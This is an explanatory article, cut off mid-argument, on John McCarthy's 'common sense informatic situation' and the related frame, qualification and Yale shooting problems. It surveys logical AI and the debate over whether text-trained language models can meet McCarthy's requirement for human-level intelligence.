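# Can large language models reach human-level intelligence? McCarthy's common sense informatic situation and the dispute over scaling text models

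## What is the common sense informatic situation?

The common sense informatic situation is a term from artificial intelligence (AI) research for the position an ordinary person is in when trying to get something done. The person knows only some of the facts, and which facts will matter is not settled in advance. The American computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term and held that no machine would reach human-level intelligence until it could handle this situation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether anything that learns this way can meet McCarthy's requirement.

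McCarthy named the field of artificial intelligence, which gave him some claim to define its goal. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he coined the term in a 1955 proposal for a conference at Dartmouth, won the Turing Award in 1971, and spent much of his career trying to give computers common sense using mathematical logic.

In *From Here to Human-Level AI* (a 1996 paper, published in a journal in 2007), McCarthy contrasted the common sense informatic situation with what he called a bounded informatic situation, in which somebody has already decided which phenomena to take into account. His usual example was celestial mechanics. An astronomer who computes an orbit from Newton's theory of gravitation leaves out the gas that streams off a comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. The astronomer makes that choice informally, before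 writing any equations. If the neglected forces turn out to matter, a person has to make a new theory.

McCarthy thought almost all AI programs of the time worked under the same restriction. One was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that it did better than medical students and practising doctors, provided its users respected its limits. But its vocabulary covered only bacteria, symptoms and treatments, not patients, deaths or events in time. So nobody could tell MYCIN that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died, as McCarthy remarked in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006).

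When a program needs to handle phenomena it wasn't built for, its designers can rebuild it. Nobody can rebuild a person this way, so people have to take new phenomena into account on their own. In his 2006 paper, McCarthy gives the example of a woman shopping for dinner. At the butcher's counter she remembers that her son, who is flying in that afternoon, likes steak, and she decides to check whether his plane is on time. The airline's flight information number, which had been irrelevant to buying meat, is now relevant.

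McCarthy traced the term to a 1989 position paper in which he asked philosophers for help with AI. In the version dated 1990, *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, he wrote that the reasoner in such a situation does not know which facts are relevant, and that an unforeseen obstacle may require knowledge that had seemed irrelevant. He had already used the phrase "common sense information situation" in his memo *What is common sense?* (1988). There he defined common sense as the ability to decide what to do in that situation, so nearly everything in his account depends on what the situation is. He thought common sense was hard to formalize because scientists build a mathematical model informally before they reason formally within it. Formalizing common sense would mean formalizing the stage before the model exists, and in many everyday problems no one ever has a model.

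### The barometer problem

McCarthy's favourite example was a physics exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. He took it from an article about how to grade the answers. The story was already popular with teachers, largely because of an essay by the American professor Alexander Calandra.

The examiner has one solution in mind, which is to calculate the building's height from barometer readings at street level and on the roof. A barometer shows air pressure as the height of the mercury column that the air can support, and the pressure at street level exceeds the pressure on the roof by the weight of the air in between. The building's height therefore equals the difference between the two readings times the density of mercury divided by the density of air. Mercury is roughly 11,000 times as dense as air, so a building 100 metres high produces a difference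 of about nine millimetres.

McCarthy listed six other answers that a student might give:

1. Drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall.
2. Measure the height and the shadow of the barometer, then the shadow of the building.
3. Rappel down the building, using the barometer as a measuring rod.
4. Lower the barometer to the ground on a string and measure the string.
5. Offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height.
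6. Ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

The grader needs more than physics to mark these answers. The first uses Galileo's law of falling bodies, *s* = ½*gt*², by which a fall of four and a half seconds means a height of about 100 metres. But applying the law also requires knowing that buildings have roofs, that a person can usually get onto them, and that an object dropped from the edge will normally fall clear to the street. The grader may also question the stopwatch reading, since at that height an error of a fifth of a second changes the result by about nine metres. The fifth answer depends on what janitors tend to know and whether a janitor would want a barometer, and requires no physics. The sixth works tolerably for an office block but fails for a cathedral.

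McCarthy thought it clearly impossible for the examiner to have listed the relevant facts before the examination. Suppose the examiner reads all six answers and then writes down every fact they involve. In another version of the story, the student hangs the barometer on a string as long as the building is tall, sets it swinging, and calculates the length from the time of one swing. The examiner's list would not include facts about pendulums. The examiner can add missing facts, but only after seeing each answer that uses them. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, allowed that there might be more solutions, involving other phenomena.

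The grader may well know all about pendulums, shadows and janitors, which a good encyclopaedia covers. The difficulty is that when he reads an answer, he has to work out for himself which of the things he knows bear on it.

The student who gives the expected answer has also solved a problem of this kind, though less obviously. The wording doesn't forbid dropping the barometer, so the student has to infer from the setting, a physics course, that only the barometer's conventional use counts. McCarthy's general view was that people reach a bounded problem by narrowing an open one, and that this narrowing is nonmonotonic reasoning, whose conclusions they may have to withdraw when they learn more facts.

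Scientists also limit which facts they consider, and they sometimes leave out one that matters. McCarthy's example in the 2006 paper is Lord Kelvin, who in the nineteenth century calculated the age of the earth from the rate at which a molten globe would cool. Kelvin's first figure was 98 million years, and he later lowered it to between 20 and 40 million. His calculation was sound, but he assumed that the heat sources he could infer from the science of his day were the only ones. Nobody knew about radioactive decay until Becquerel discovered it in 1896, so checking the cooling equations more carefully would not have exposed the mistake.

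McCarthy argued that probability, the standard way of dealing with incomplete facts, does not solve this problem, because an uncertain situation can still be bounded if its set of possibilities (the sample space, in statistics) is bounded. A roulette player does not know where the ball will stop, but the wheel has a known number of pockets and the ball will stop in one of them. Similarly, the examiner could put a probability of 90 per cent on the pressure answer and spread the rest over the other six, but the pendulum would get no probability because it is not among the possibilities. The examiner could add a category for "anything else" and give it two per cent. The probabilities would then cover every answer, but they would not help the examiner decide whether an answer in that category is any good.

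In the 1990 version of his paper, McCarthy noted that someone might suppose there could be a probabilistic theory of the common sense world, and that nobody had yet produced one. He did not claim to have shown that such a theory is impossible.

### What McCarthy claimed, and what he did not

McCarthy's main claim in the 1996 paper was that the key to human-level AI is to make systems that succeed in the common sense informatic situation. He offered no proof, but the reasoning is clear. A program that works only in bounded situations needs a person to set the bounds. People do that for themselves, so such a program does less than a person, however well it does the rest. McCarthy complained that researchers had lost sight of this by quietly redefining AI so that people kept the part of the job that machines could not do.

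This makes a reasonable case that success in the common sense informatic situation is necessary for human-level AI. It is harder to say whether it is also sufficient, although McCarthy wrote as though it more or less were, since he summed up all the remaining problems as that of succeeding there. He also set no threshold for success. The closest he came was in the 2006 paper, where he said that a program has common sense if it can act effectively in this situation, using the available information to achieve its goals. In the same paper he admitted that no one fully understood the situation, and he called understanding it the biggest single problem in AI. Anyone applying the requirement to an actual machine therefore has to decide what would count as meeting it.

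McCarthy was more certain that the requirement does not depend on how one builds the machine. The 1996 paper lists several obstacles, including the frame problem (in its narrow sense, how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged), and he expected them to arise for any approach. The abstract of a lecture from the same period, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, describes the tasks ahead as "independent of the AI methodology chosen". In slides dated March 2004, McCarthy (2004) held that neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, faced the same requirements as programs that reason in logic.

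McCarthy allowed that routes other than logic might work, calling logic "one path" in the 1990 version of his paper. In the 1996 paper he granted that people do not seem to use logic as their basic way of representing things, and that something else might therefore work better for AI, although in his opinion logic had given the best results so far. He thought that imitating human psychology or the brain should eventually succeed as well. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* he wrote of the two lines of research, "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking."

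In the 2004 slides, McCarthy said that more of the same would not produce human-level AI, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the same kind in Cyc (a large hand-built database of common sense knowledge), or bigger neural nets. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. In 2006 he wrote that no amount of computer power would be enough without common sense, and in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if people knew how to program them.

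McCarthy's 2004 answer was about the neural nets of that time, so it isn't a verdict on today's language models. Elsewhere in the slides he wrote that neural nets should work eventually if they took a more general approach. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he discussed the old proposal for a machine that would improve by reading and by learning from experience. He said that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading, but that someone would eventually make the idea work. He died in 2011 and never wrote about large language models, so later writers have had to consider whether these models contain the new ideas he was waiting for.

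In the journal version of *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) said that no one could reliably predict when human-level AI would arrive, because it almost certainly required new ideas. He said it would take "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years", but he was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

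The network has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set by training. They run the network over an enormous body of text and, at each point, compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the average penalty. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the result is an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of stored replies. The weights then stay fixed. In ordinary use, the model can draw on what it learned in training, the text it is given, and whatever the surrounding software fetches.

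Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation that goes into it. It is no longer the only source of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers continued to train larger models over the previous year, but they also made significant gains with techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. To build these systems, known as reasoning models, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward can come from an automatic check, for instance on the answer to a mathematics problem. For conversational manners, it usually comes from the preferences of human raters. Both kinds of training,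 as Lin stresses, alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

Two more additions matter for the dispute: developers increasingly train models on images and other material as well as text, and they connect models to tools. Text-only models are therefore now one kind among several. To connect a model to tools, developers surround it with software that can treat some of its output as an instruction, such as to search a database or run a program, and feed the result back in as new text. A model that works through many such steps towards a goal is called an agent. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genetics. Language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin concludes that "next-token prediction" accurately describes the mechanism but is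 a poor guide to what a whole system can do.

A language model works with probabilities over a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but this does not by itself put it in a bounded informatic situation. An alphabet is also fixed, and it does not limit what people can write about. A string of tokens can describe a pendulum as easily as a janitor. If language models do fall short of McCarthy's requirement, the reason has to lie in what they learn from their training and how they use it.

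The question is then whether a language model can succeed in the common sense informatic situation, where it must work out for itself which facts are relevant to a problem with no set limits. Critics say that a model trained to predict text learns how people describe the world but not how the world works, and that making the model larger doesn't change this. Their argument applies most directly to text-only models, and they disagree about how much images, tools and reinforcement learning affect it. Others hold that people write about everything that matters to them, so a program must acquire much of their common sense to become very good at predicting what they write, and that further training will supply what is missing. Some of them believe that the best models already succeed in the common sense informatic situation.

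## Which problems did McCarthy think a human-level system must solve?

McCarthy's list of problems grew out of one example, a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. He used it in his 1958 conference paper *Programs with Common Sense* to explain the Advice Taker, a program he proposed to build. The program would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language, deduce further sentences from them, and act whenever it deduced a command.

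Such a program was attractive because anyone could improve it by telling it things. Researchers already knew ways to make a machine that could in principle learn any behaviour, for instance by trying out one network of artificial neurons after another. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour may not correspond to any simple change in the network. A person can make the same change after hearing one sentence. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it for itself. A quarter of a century later, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) still described the usual ways of changing a program as "education by brain surgery".

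### The trip to the airport

For the trip McCarthy wrote down seventeen premises. Several give locations: I am at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the county. Two more are that home is walkable and that the county is drivable. A rule connects them:

`at(I, start) ∧ at(start, area) ∧ at(end, area) ∧ walkable(area) → can(go(start, end, walking))`

If I am at one place, and that place and another are both in a walkable area, then I can walk from the first to the second. I am at my desk, and the desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so I can walk to the car. The rule for driving is similar, but it also requires that the car is at the starting point and that I am at the car. Home and the airport are both in a drivable county, so I can then drive to the airport. Given that I want to be at the airport, the program deduces `do(go(desk, car,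 walking))` and carries out that action.

None of this is hard, but McCarthy was concerned with where the premises came from. He required every premise except the goal and my present position to be something that a machine able to find its way around would know anyway. If a programmer had added facts just for this trip, the programmer would have supplied the common sense.

The machine would also know many other facts, and it could not run its deductions on all of them at once. McCarthy therefore wrote that any intelligence the Advice Taker had would lie in the procedures that chose the premises. In the procedure he sketched, the rules about walking and driving would be stored under the heading of wanting to be somewhere. The program would look under that heading, then search upwards from the desk and the airport, through the places that contain them, until it reached one that contained both.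 The sketch works for this trip, but McCarthy had decided himself what to store under each heading, and he could only hope that readers would find his choices plausible.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel assigned it to the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight. The right decision also depended on the time of the flight, the distance, the speed of the car and thousands of other things that McCarthy had left out, and an argument that included them all would be many orders of magnitude more complex. The decisive question, he said, was how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the ones to use as premises. He did not think any program could, for any given problem,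 divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant.

McCarthy replied that he had not meant to solve a practical problem. The logic was supposed to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee the premises, and the conclusion was only that the man should walk to his car, not that he would reach the airport. He also explained why he had left out the convenient premise "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A county with *n* places has *n*(*n* − 1) such sentences, or 9,900 for a hundred places. People plainly do not carry all of these in their heads, so giving them to the machine would be cheating. All 9,900 follow from one rule, together with the fact that the county is drivable and a hundred facts about what is in the county.

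McCarthy answered the complaint about missing premises well. He granted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make the rest easy to add. He did not answer the question of how to pick out the relevant facts. This question is central to what he named, thirty years later, the common sense informatic situation, and philosophers later called the question the frame problem too, in a broad sense of the term.

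### Situations and frame axioms

A statement such as `at(I, desk)` is true before the walk and false after it, and the notation of the airport example had no general way of showing when a fact holds. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, supplied one, which they called the situation calculus. A situation is the state of the whole world at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, but one can state facts about it, so every fact that may change takes the situation as an extra argument. The expression `result(a, s)` stands for the situation that comes about when somebody performs action *a* in situation *s*. The walk to the car then looks like this:

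`at(I, desk, s) → at(I, car, result(go(desk, car, walking), s))`

If I am at the desk in some situation and I walk to the car, then I am at the car in the resulting situation.

The next step is to drive, and for that the car must still be at home. The axioms so far don't rule out that my walk across the room moved it. We have to add another axiom stating that if the car is at home before the walk, it is still there afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes met this difficulty when they tried to prove that a person could telephone someone by looking up the number and dialling it. They had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the telephone book.

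Such statements are called frame axioms, and their number grows quickly. With 20 actions and 50 facts that can change, there are 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, 40 pairs need an axiom describing a change, and the other 960 need a frame axiom, such as "painting the door does not move the car." Each new action adds up to 50 more. This is the frame problem in its narrow sense.

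People do not store 960 such statements. They assume that things stay as they are unless something happens to change them, and a single rule can express this:

`holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))`

If fact *f* holds in situation *s*, and *f* is not abnormal with respect to action *a*, then *f* still holds after *a*. But the program then needs a way to establish that the car's location is not abnormal with respect to walking. If somebody must write that down for every pair of fact and action, the program still needs 960 axioms.

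The idea of McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), was to let the program jump to the conclusion. Circumscription is the assumption that the things which one can show to have a property are the only things that have it. Here the property is abnormality. Write *A*(*ab*) for all the axioms taken together. Circumscription adds, in its simplest form, this further axiom:

`∀ab′ [A(ab′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z (ab(z) ↔ ab′(z))]`

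Here *ab′* is any other way of deciding what counts as abnormal. If *ab′* fits the axioms and covers only things that *ab* covers, it must cover all of them. So *ab* is as small as the axioms allow, and nothing counts as abnormal without a reason.

Reasoning of this kind is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. In an example from McCarthy's 1983 lecture, if you know that someone has a car, you may conclude that you can ask them for a ride. You withdraw the conclusion when you hear that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) treats birds in the same way. A bird can fly unless it is abnormal with respect to flying, so Tweety the bird can fly. If we add that Tweety is an ostrich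 and that ostriches are abnormal in this way, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the earlier axioms are unchanged.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, two computer scientists at Yale, checked whether this worked on a very small story. In Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, a person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at the person. There are four axioms:

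1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone fires the loaded gun at the person, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact persists through any action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

Everyone who hears the story concludes that the person dies. That outcome has one abnormality, because being alive does not persist through the shot. But the axioms also allow the gun to somehow become unloaded during the wait, so that the person survives. That outcome also has one abnormality, because being loaded does not persist through the wait. Neither set of abnormalities contains a smaller set that satisfies the axioms, so circumscription allows both outcomes and supports only the conclusions they share. The person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead after it.

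The unwanted story comes from reasoning backwards. If we assume the victim stays alive through the shot, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired, and since it was loaded before the wait, waiting must have unloaded it. Each step is valid, but people avoid this conclusion because they reason forwards in time. Another Yale researcher, Yoav Shoham, proposed a rule that does the same by preferring stories in which the abnormalities come as late as possible, which gives the expected death. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this rule would give the wrong answer if several years passed between the loading and the shot, since no one should then assume the gun is still loaded.

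Hanks and McDermott found the same trouble in the two main rivals of circumscription, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. They were more annoyed that getting the right answer depended entirely on the preference for late abnormalities, which came from knowledge about time and causes. Once somebody had found that preference, the circumscription axioms that expressed it were "hopefully harmless decorations". This was good evidence against researchers' hope that one simple addition to logic would capture everyday assumptions on any subject.

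Later work did better on the frame problem itself. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, a survey of the field, report that other examples defeated Shoham's rule as well, and that the situation changed when Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 that needs no nonmonotonic logic. Reiter wrote one axiom for each fact, giving every condition under which it holds after an action. For the shooting story two are enough:

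`loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)`

`alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))`

In the Yale story, the gun is loaded after the loading, and it is still loaded after the wait because it was loaded before, so the shot kills. The method needs about 50 axioms for 50 facts, instead of 1,000. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert 1994) reports that a related method of Lenhart Schubert's also did well on about a dozen test problems, including the Yale story.

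Reiter's solution works, but only where somebody has already decided what can happen, which is a bounded informatic situation. The double arrow means that the axiom lists everything that can change the fact. In the axioms above, nothing can unload the gun, so if a bystander takes out the cartridge during the wait, a person has to rewrite the axiom.

### What goes without saying

Two further problems concern an action's preconditions and its side effects. The qualification problem is how to act without listing every precondition. Passengers need a ticket to fly, and that requirement is easy to write down. They also need to be wearing clothes, but McCarthy remarked that no travel agent tells a customer so. An agent could not mention every requirement of this sort. In their example of a telephone call, McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that might go wrong, including a page torn out of the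 phone book and a number inked over, and observed that one can think of as many more as one likes.

McCarthy wanted a reasoner to assume that unstated conditions hold until it has evidence against one of them. A traveller planning a trip to the airport normally doesn't need to consider whether they have clothes, but should if their clothes have just vanished from the changing room. Checking every condition would keep a program from ever acting, but it must check some to avoid occasional absurd mistakes, such as advising a person to walk to the car wash to wash their car, as some language models have done.

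Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues see this as a problem with modelling anything, rather than with representing actions, because a model leaves things out. That seems right, but the problem remains at the stage before the model exists, which McCarthy wanted machines to carry out for themselves.

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects. Flipping a switch lights a bulb, which lights the room, so that someone can now read there, though a description of the switch wouldn't mention reading. The survey gives an example with two switches, *a* and *b*, and a lamp that is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. Switch *a* is up, *b* is down, and the lamp is off. If someone flips *a*, the lamp comes on. But a program that only minimizes changes can just as well infer that the lamp stays off and switch *b* flips by itself, since this also makes one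 extra change. The usual remedy works, but it again relies on a person to mark the switches as things that actions change directly and the lamp as something that depends on them.

### Mount Everest, canaries and cholera

The problems so far concern actions. The rest of McCarthy's list is more general.

McCarthy thought a human-level system must reach firm conclusions using approximate concepts, which are concepts without exact boundaries. One of his examples was Mount Everest. There is no fact of the matter about whether many of the rocks on its lower slopes belong to the mountain, yet it is true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953 and that McCarthy never set foot on it. His other example was the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but no study of chickens will settle whether one is better off living in a comfortable yard until it is slaughtered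 or loose among the foxes. McCarthy thought it a waste of time to define such concepts precisely.

People's knowledge of physical things is also incomplete. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy used the wind as his example. Physicists can describe moving air by its density, temperature and velocity at every point, together with the equations of fluid flow, but nobody standing in the wind has that information. A person knows only that the wind is strong, gusty and more or less from the west, and a machine needs a language that can express this. Everyone can also tell, without solving any equations, that water from a glass knocked off a table will not splash ten feet.

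Reasoning about context is the ability to work within a set of assumptions and to step outside them. For example, a canary is a bird, but in a 1930s gangster film it is an informer. McCarthy's bird axioms allowed for such exceptions by stating that a canary is a bird unless it is abnormal in a particular respect. He later preferred to treat contexts as objects, using the formula `ist(c, p)` to mean that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. A human-level system would also have to step outside the widest context it had used so far, as an astronomer does on realizing that gravity alone doesn't explain a comet's path.

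Introspection is knowledge of one's own state of mind. "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it" is a good argument that rests on a fact about the speaker's memory. A system also needs introspection to judge whether it is using its thinking time well, and to notice when it lacks the information to solve a problem and must look elsewhere. The medical program MYCIN had no such ability. McCarthy reported that when a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but most likely after the patient had died of cholera. A doctor would know to treat the loss of fluids, and would know that MYCIN couldn't help with that.

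Elaboration tolerance is the ability to take in an added fact about a problem without starting over. Someone working out a building's height by dropping a barometer can carry on after learning halfway through that the stopwatch is inaccurate or missing. McCarthy's standard example was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A program can solve it by tracking the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. A variation puts one oar on each bank, and one oar can move the boat with one person in it, but two people need both. A person can take this in at once, but somebody has to redesign the program because it doesn't represent oars. Researchers have since used the puzzle and its variations to test language models.

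McCarthy applied a similar standard to learning. He wrote in 2000 that no learning program would reach human generality if its designer gave it a fixed and limited set of concepts. To learn many important concepts, he argued, a program would need "more than a set of weights". Language models do store their knowledge in weights, but nobody gives them a fixed list of concepts, so his reason doesn't directly apply to them. Whether their weights can hold the important concepts has to be tested by experiment.

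McCarthy doubted that a human-level program, even one that worked by logic, would contain a separate part for each item on his list. The list therefore describes what a system must be able to do, and one can apply it to a language model without looking for frame axioms inside it.

### How far logical AI got

By McCarthy's own account, work on logical reasoning programs had not gone nearly far enough. Cordell Green's 1969 program, modeled on the Advice Taker, was very slow. A planning program called STRIPS soon ran faster, but it could consider only limited kinds of facts. In 1984 McCarthy said that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription.

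McCarthy had hoped that minimizing abnormality would be enough to express common sense knowledge in general. Shortly before his paper was due, he found a counterexample. Suppose that things normally don't fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary. Tweety must be an exception to one of the two rules, but circumscription doesn't determine which, so the program cannot conclude that a canary flies. The shooting problem has the same pattern. McCarthy could repair the example by ranking one rule above the other, but he had no general method for deciding the ranks. In the 1996 paper he wrote that the plan "didn't work out when I tried it", though he still believed that some common mechanism would.

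In the same paper, McCarthy wrote that the widest gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search for an answer. In the 1950s he had advertised that the Advice Taker would hold its heuristics as sentences, so that people could add to them and the program could reason about them. Almost forty years later, he wrote, neither he nor anyone else had been able to get started on this, apart from some progress that Josefina Sierra-Santibañez was about to report.

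In 2000 McCarthy judged that the field had not solved how to represent what an intelligent agent knows or how to use that knowledge. Several newer formalisms could handle the shooting problem by then, but describing an ordinary object was still an unsolved problem. McCarthy thought that researchers were not close to a language for expressing what a person knows about a pocket knife that makes it possible to find it in a pocket by touch or open the blade without looking.

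Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues judge the field more favorably, against narrower aims. They describe research on action and change as very productive until the late 1990s. It produced several workable solutions to the frame problem, languages for describing actions compactly, and a good understanding of how much computation each one requires. Planning programs use such languages. But they also find that the approaches based on minimizing change are very complex and still miss conclusions that people draw immediately, and that the situation calculus is hard to turn into efficient programs. In all the successful systems, a person chooses the facts and actions beforehand.

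The other approach was to supply the knowledge first. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, and his staff spent decades writing common sense knowledge in a logical language. McCarthy had wanted something similar, a general store of everyday facts that any program could use. In 2000 he called Cyc useful, but thought that logical AI would have to advance further before Cyc could reach its full potential. Cyc has not yet produced human-level common sense.

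One reason is that a store of facts, however large, answers only the easier half of Bar-Hillel's objection. McCarthy had noted in 1984 that a common sense database would also need some way of specifying which facts to take into account for a given problem, and every fact that Cyc's staff added gave a program one more to choose from. He returned to the point in 2000, while discussing how a reasoner might reduce an open situation to a list of possibilities and assign them probabilities. He wrote that it should do so by whatever techniques researchers developed for limiting the phenomena to consider, and added that readers might take this as "a confession that I don't know these techniques".

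## Why might training on text not be enough?

McCarthy never found a general technique for limiting the facts that a reasoner considers. Language models appear to work without one. Nobody sorts a model's facts by topic or writes axioms for it, and whatever ability it has to pick out relevant facts comes from training. Critics doubt that predicting text can teach this ability, though they rarely use McCarthy's terms.

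In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) ask what a machine would need in order to learn what words mean and use them for its own goals. They conclude that it must handle problems with "no a priori boundary to what information is relevant". This is essentially McCarthy's common sense informatic situation, though they don't use his term. They doubt that current language models can handle it.

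Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, judges language models by a definition of intelligence that McCarthy and Hayes gave in 1969. An entity is intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can answer a wide variety of questions from this model, can get more information from the world when it needs to, and can perform the tasks that its goals demand and its physical abilities permit. Rapaport finds it unclear whether language models meet any of these conditions. He thinks that at best they can answer many questions, but not from a model of the world. He is too harsh about their ability to get more information, because he mostly sets aside the difference between a language model and the software around it. A language model with access to a database can look things up. His doubts about the world model and the goals are harder to answer, and other critics share them.

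### Does a fixed vocabulary set the bounds?

The argument that sticks most closely to McCarthy's distinction concerns the way a language model produces text:

1. A system is in a bounded informatic situation if somebody has fixed the possibilities in advance.
2. Developers fix a language model's list of tokens before they train it, and every prediction is a set of probabilities over that list.
3. Therefore a language model is always in a bounded informatic situation.

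Nunes and Antunes defend a version of this, which they call the prediction frame problem. They recognize that developers have a partial answer, since several tokens together can spell a rare word, and a list of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore covers far more words than that. But they reply that the designer still chooses the tokens, much as the designer of a logical program chose what to represent. A model also cannot learn a word that its tokens cannot spell.

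The trouble is that "possibilities" means phenomena in the first premise and tokens in the second. McCarthy's medical example, MYCIN, was bounded because nobody could tell it that the previous patient had died. Anyone can tell a language model that. The model's probability for a whole string of tokens is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn:

`P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)`

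In the standard design, a language model gives every possible next token a probability greater than zero, so every string that the tokens can spell has some probability. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. McCarthy's examiner left the pendulum method off a list of seven ways to measure a building with a barometer, and so gave it no probability. A language model gives a description of that method its own probability, separate from everything else the examiner forgot. Whether that probability is sensible depends on what the model has learned.

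Many current models can also fall back on tokens for single bytes, which let them spell anything a computer stores as text. New words are not much of an obstacle either. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, made up an object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. She asked thirteen models to imagine a story about it and to explain how its warmth might relate to the light. Four commercial models averaged between 48 and 57 points out of 60. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, so the scores are rough, but a model that could not take in a new word would probably not have written coherent answers about one.

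Nunes and Antunes make a stronger objection when they point out that the weights stay fixed after training. A model can use the word "kluben" while the definition is in its context, but this doesn't change its weights. The objection concerns how models learn, so a longer list of tokens would not answer it.

### What nobody writes down

In most of what they write, people are as reticent as McCarthy's travel agent, who never mentions clothes, and this suggests an argument about the training data:

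1. People mostly leave out what they expect their readers to know already.
2. Common sense consists largely of what people expect each other to know.
3. A text-only model learns only from what people have written.
4. So its training data under-reports the very knowledge that common sense requires.

Linguists use the term reporting bias for people's tendency to leave out of their writing what everyone takes for granted. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted verbs in a huge collection of web text for *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) and found "murdered" about four times as often as "breathed". A program that judged how often things happen by how often they are mentioned would wrongly conclude that people murder more often than they breathe. The Cyc project's staff addressed a similar problem by typing in facts that nobody else would bother to state.

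But a language model estimates what people write in a given context, not how often things happen. People seldom write that somebody breathed, but when asked whether sleeping people breathe, they nearly always write yes. Text also presupposes much that it doesn't state. A newspaper reports that a man boarded a plane naked only because passengers normally wear clothes, so a reader who didn't know the custom could infer it from the report. Some authors even state the obvious, for children or language learners.

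Experiments partly support this reply. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models judged the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned events better than one would expect from the text alone. The same models, which were tiny by current standards, overestimated very rare events and so amplified the bias in their training data. The argument is therefore right about the data, but it doesn't settle what a model can infer from the data. It is strongest for facts that hardly ever matter, because little text states or presupposes them.

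### Words without the world

Other critics think that text lacks something no inference could restore. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of the two. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other islander, with a bear approaching, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus is no help, since it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. The argument behind the story is this:

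1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as objects and speakers' intentions.
2. Text contains only words.
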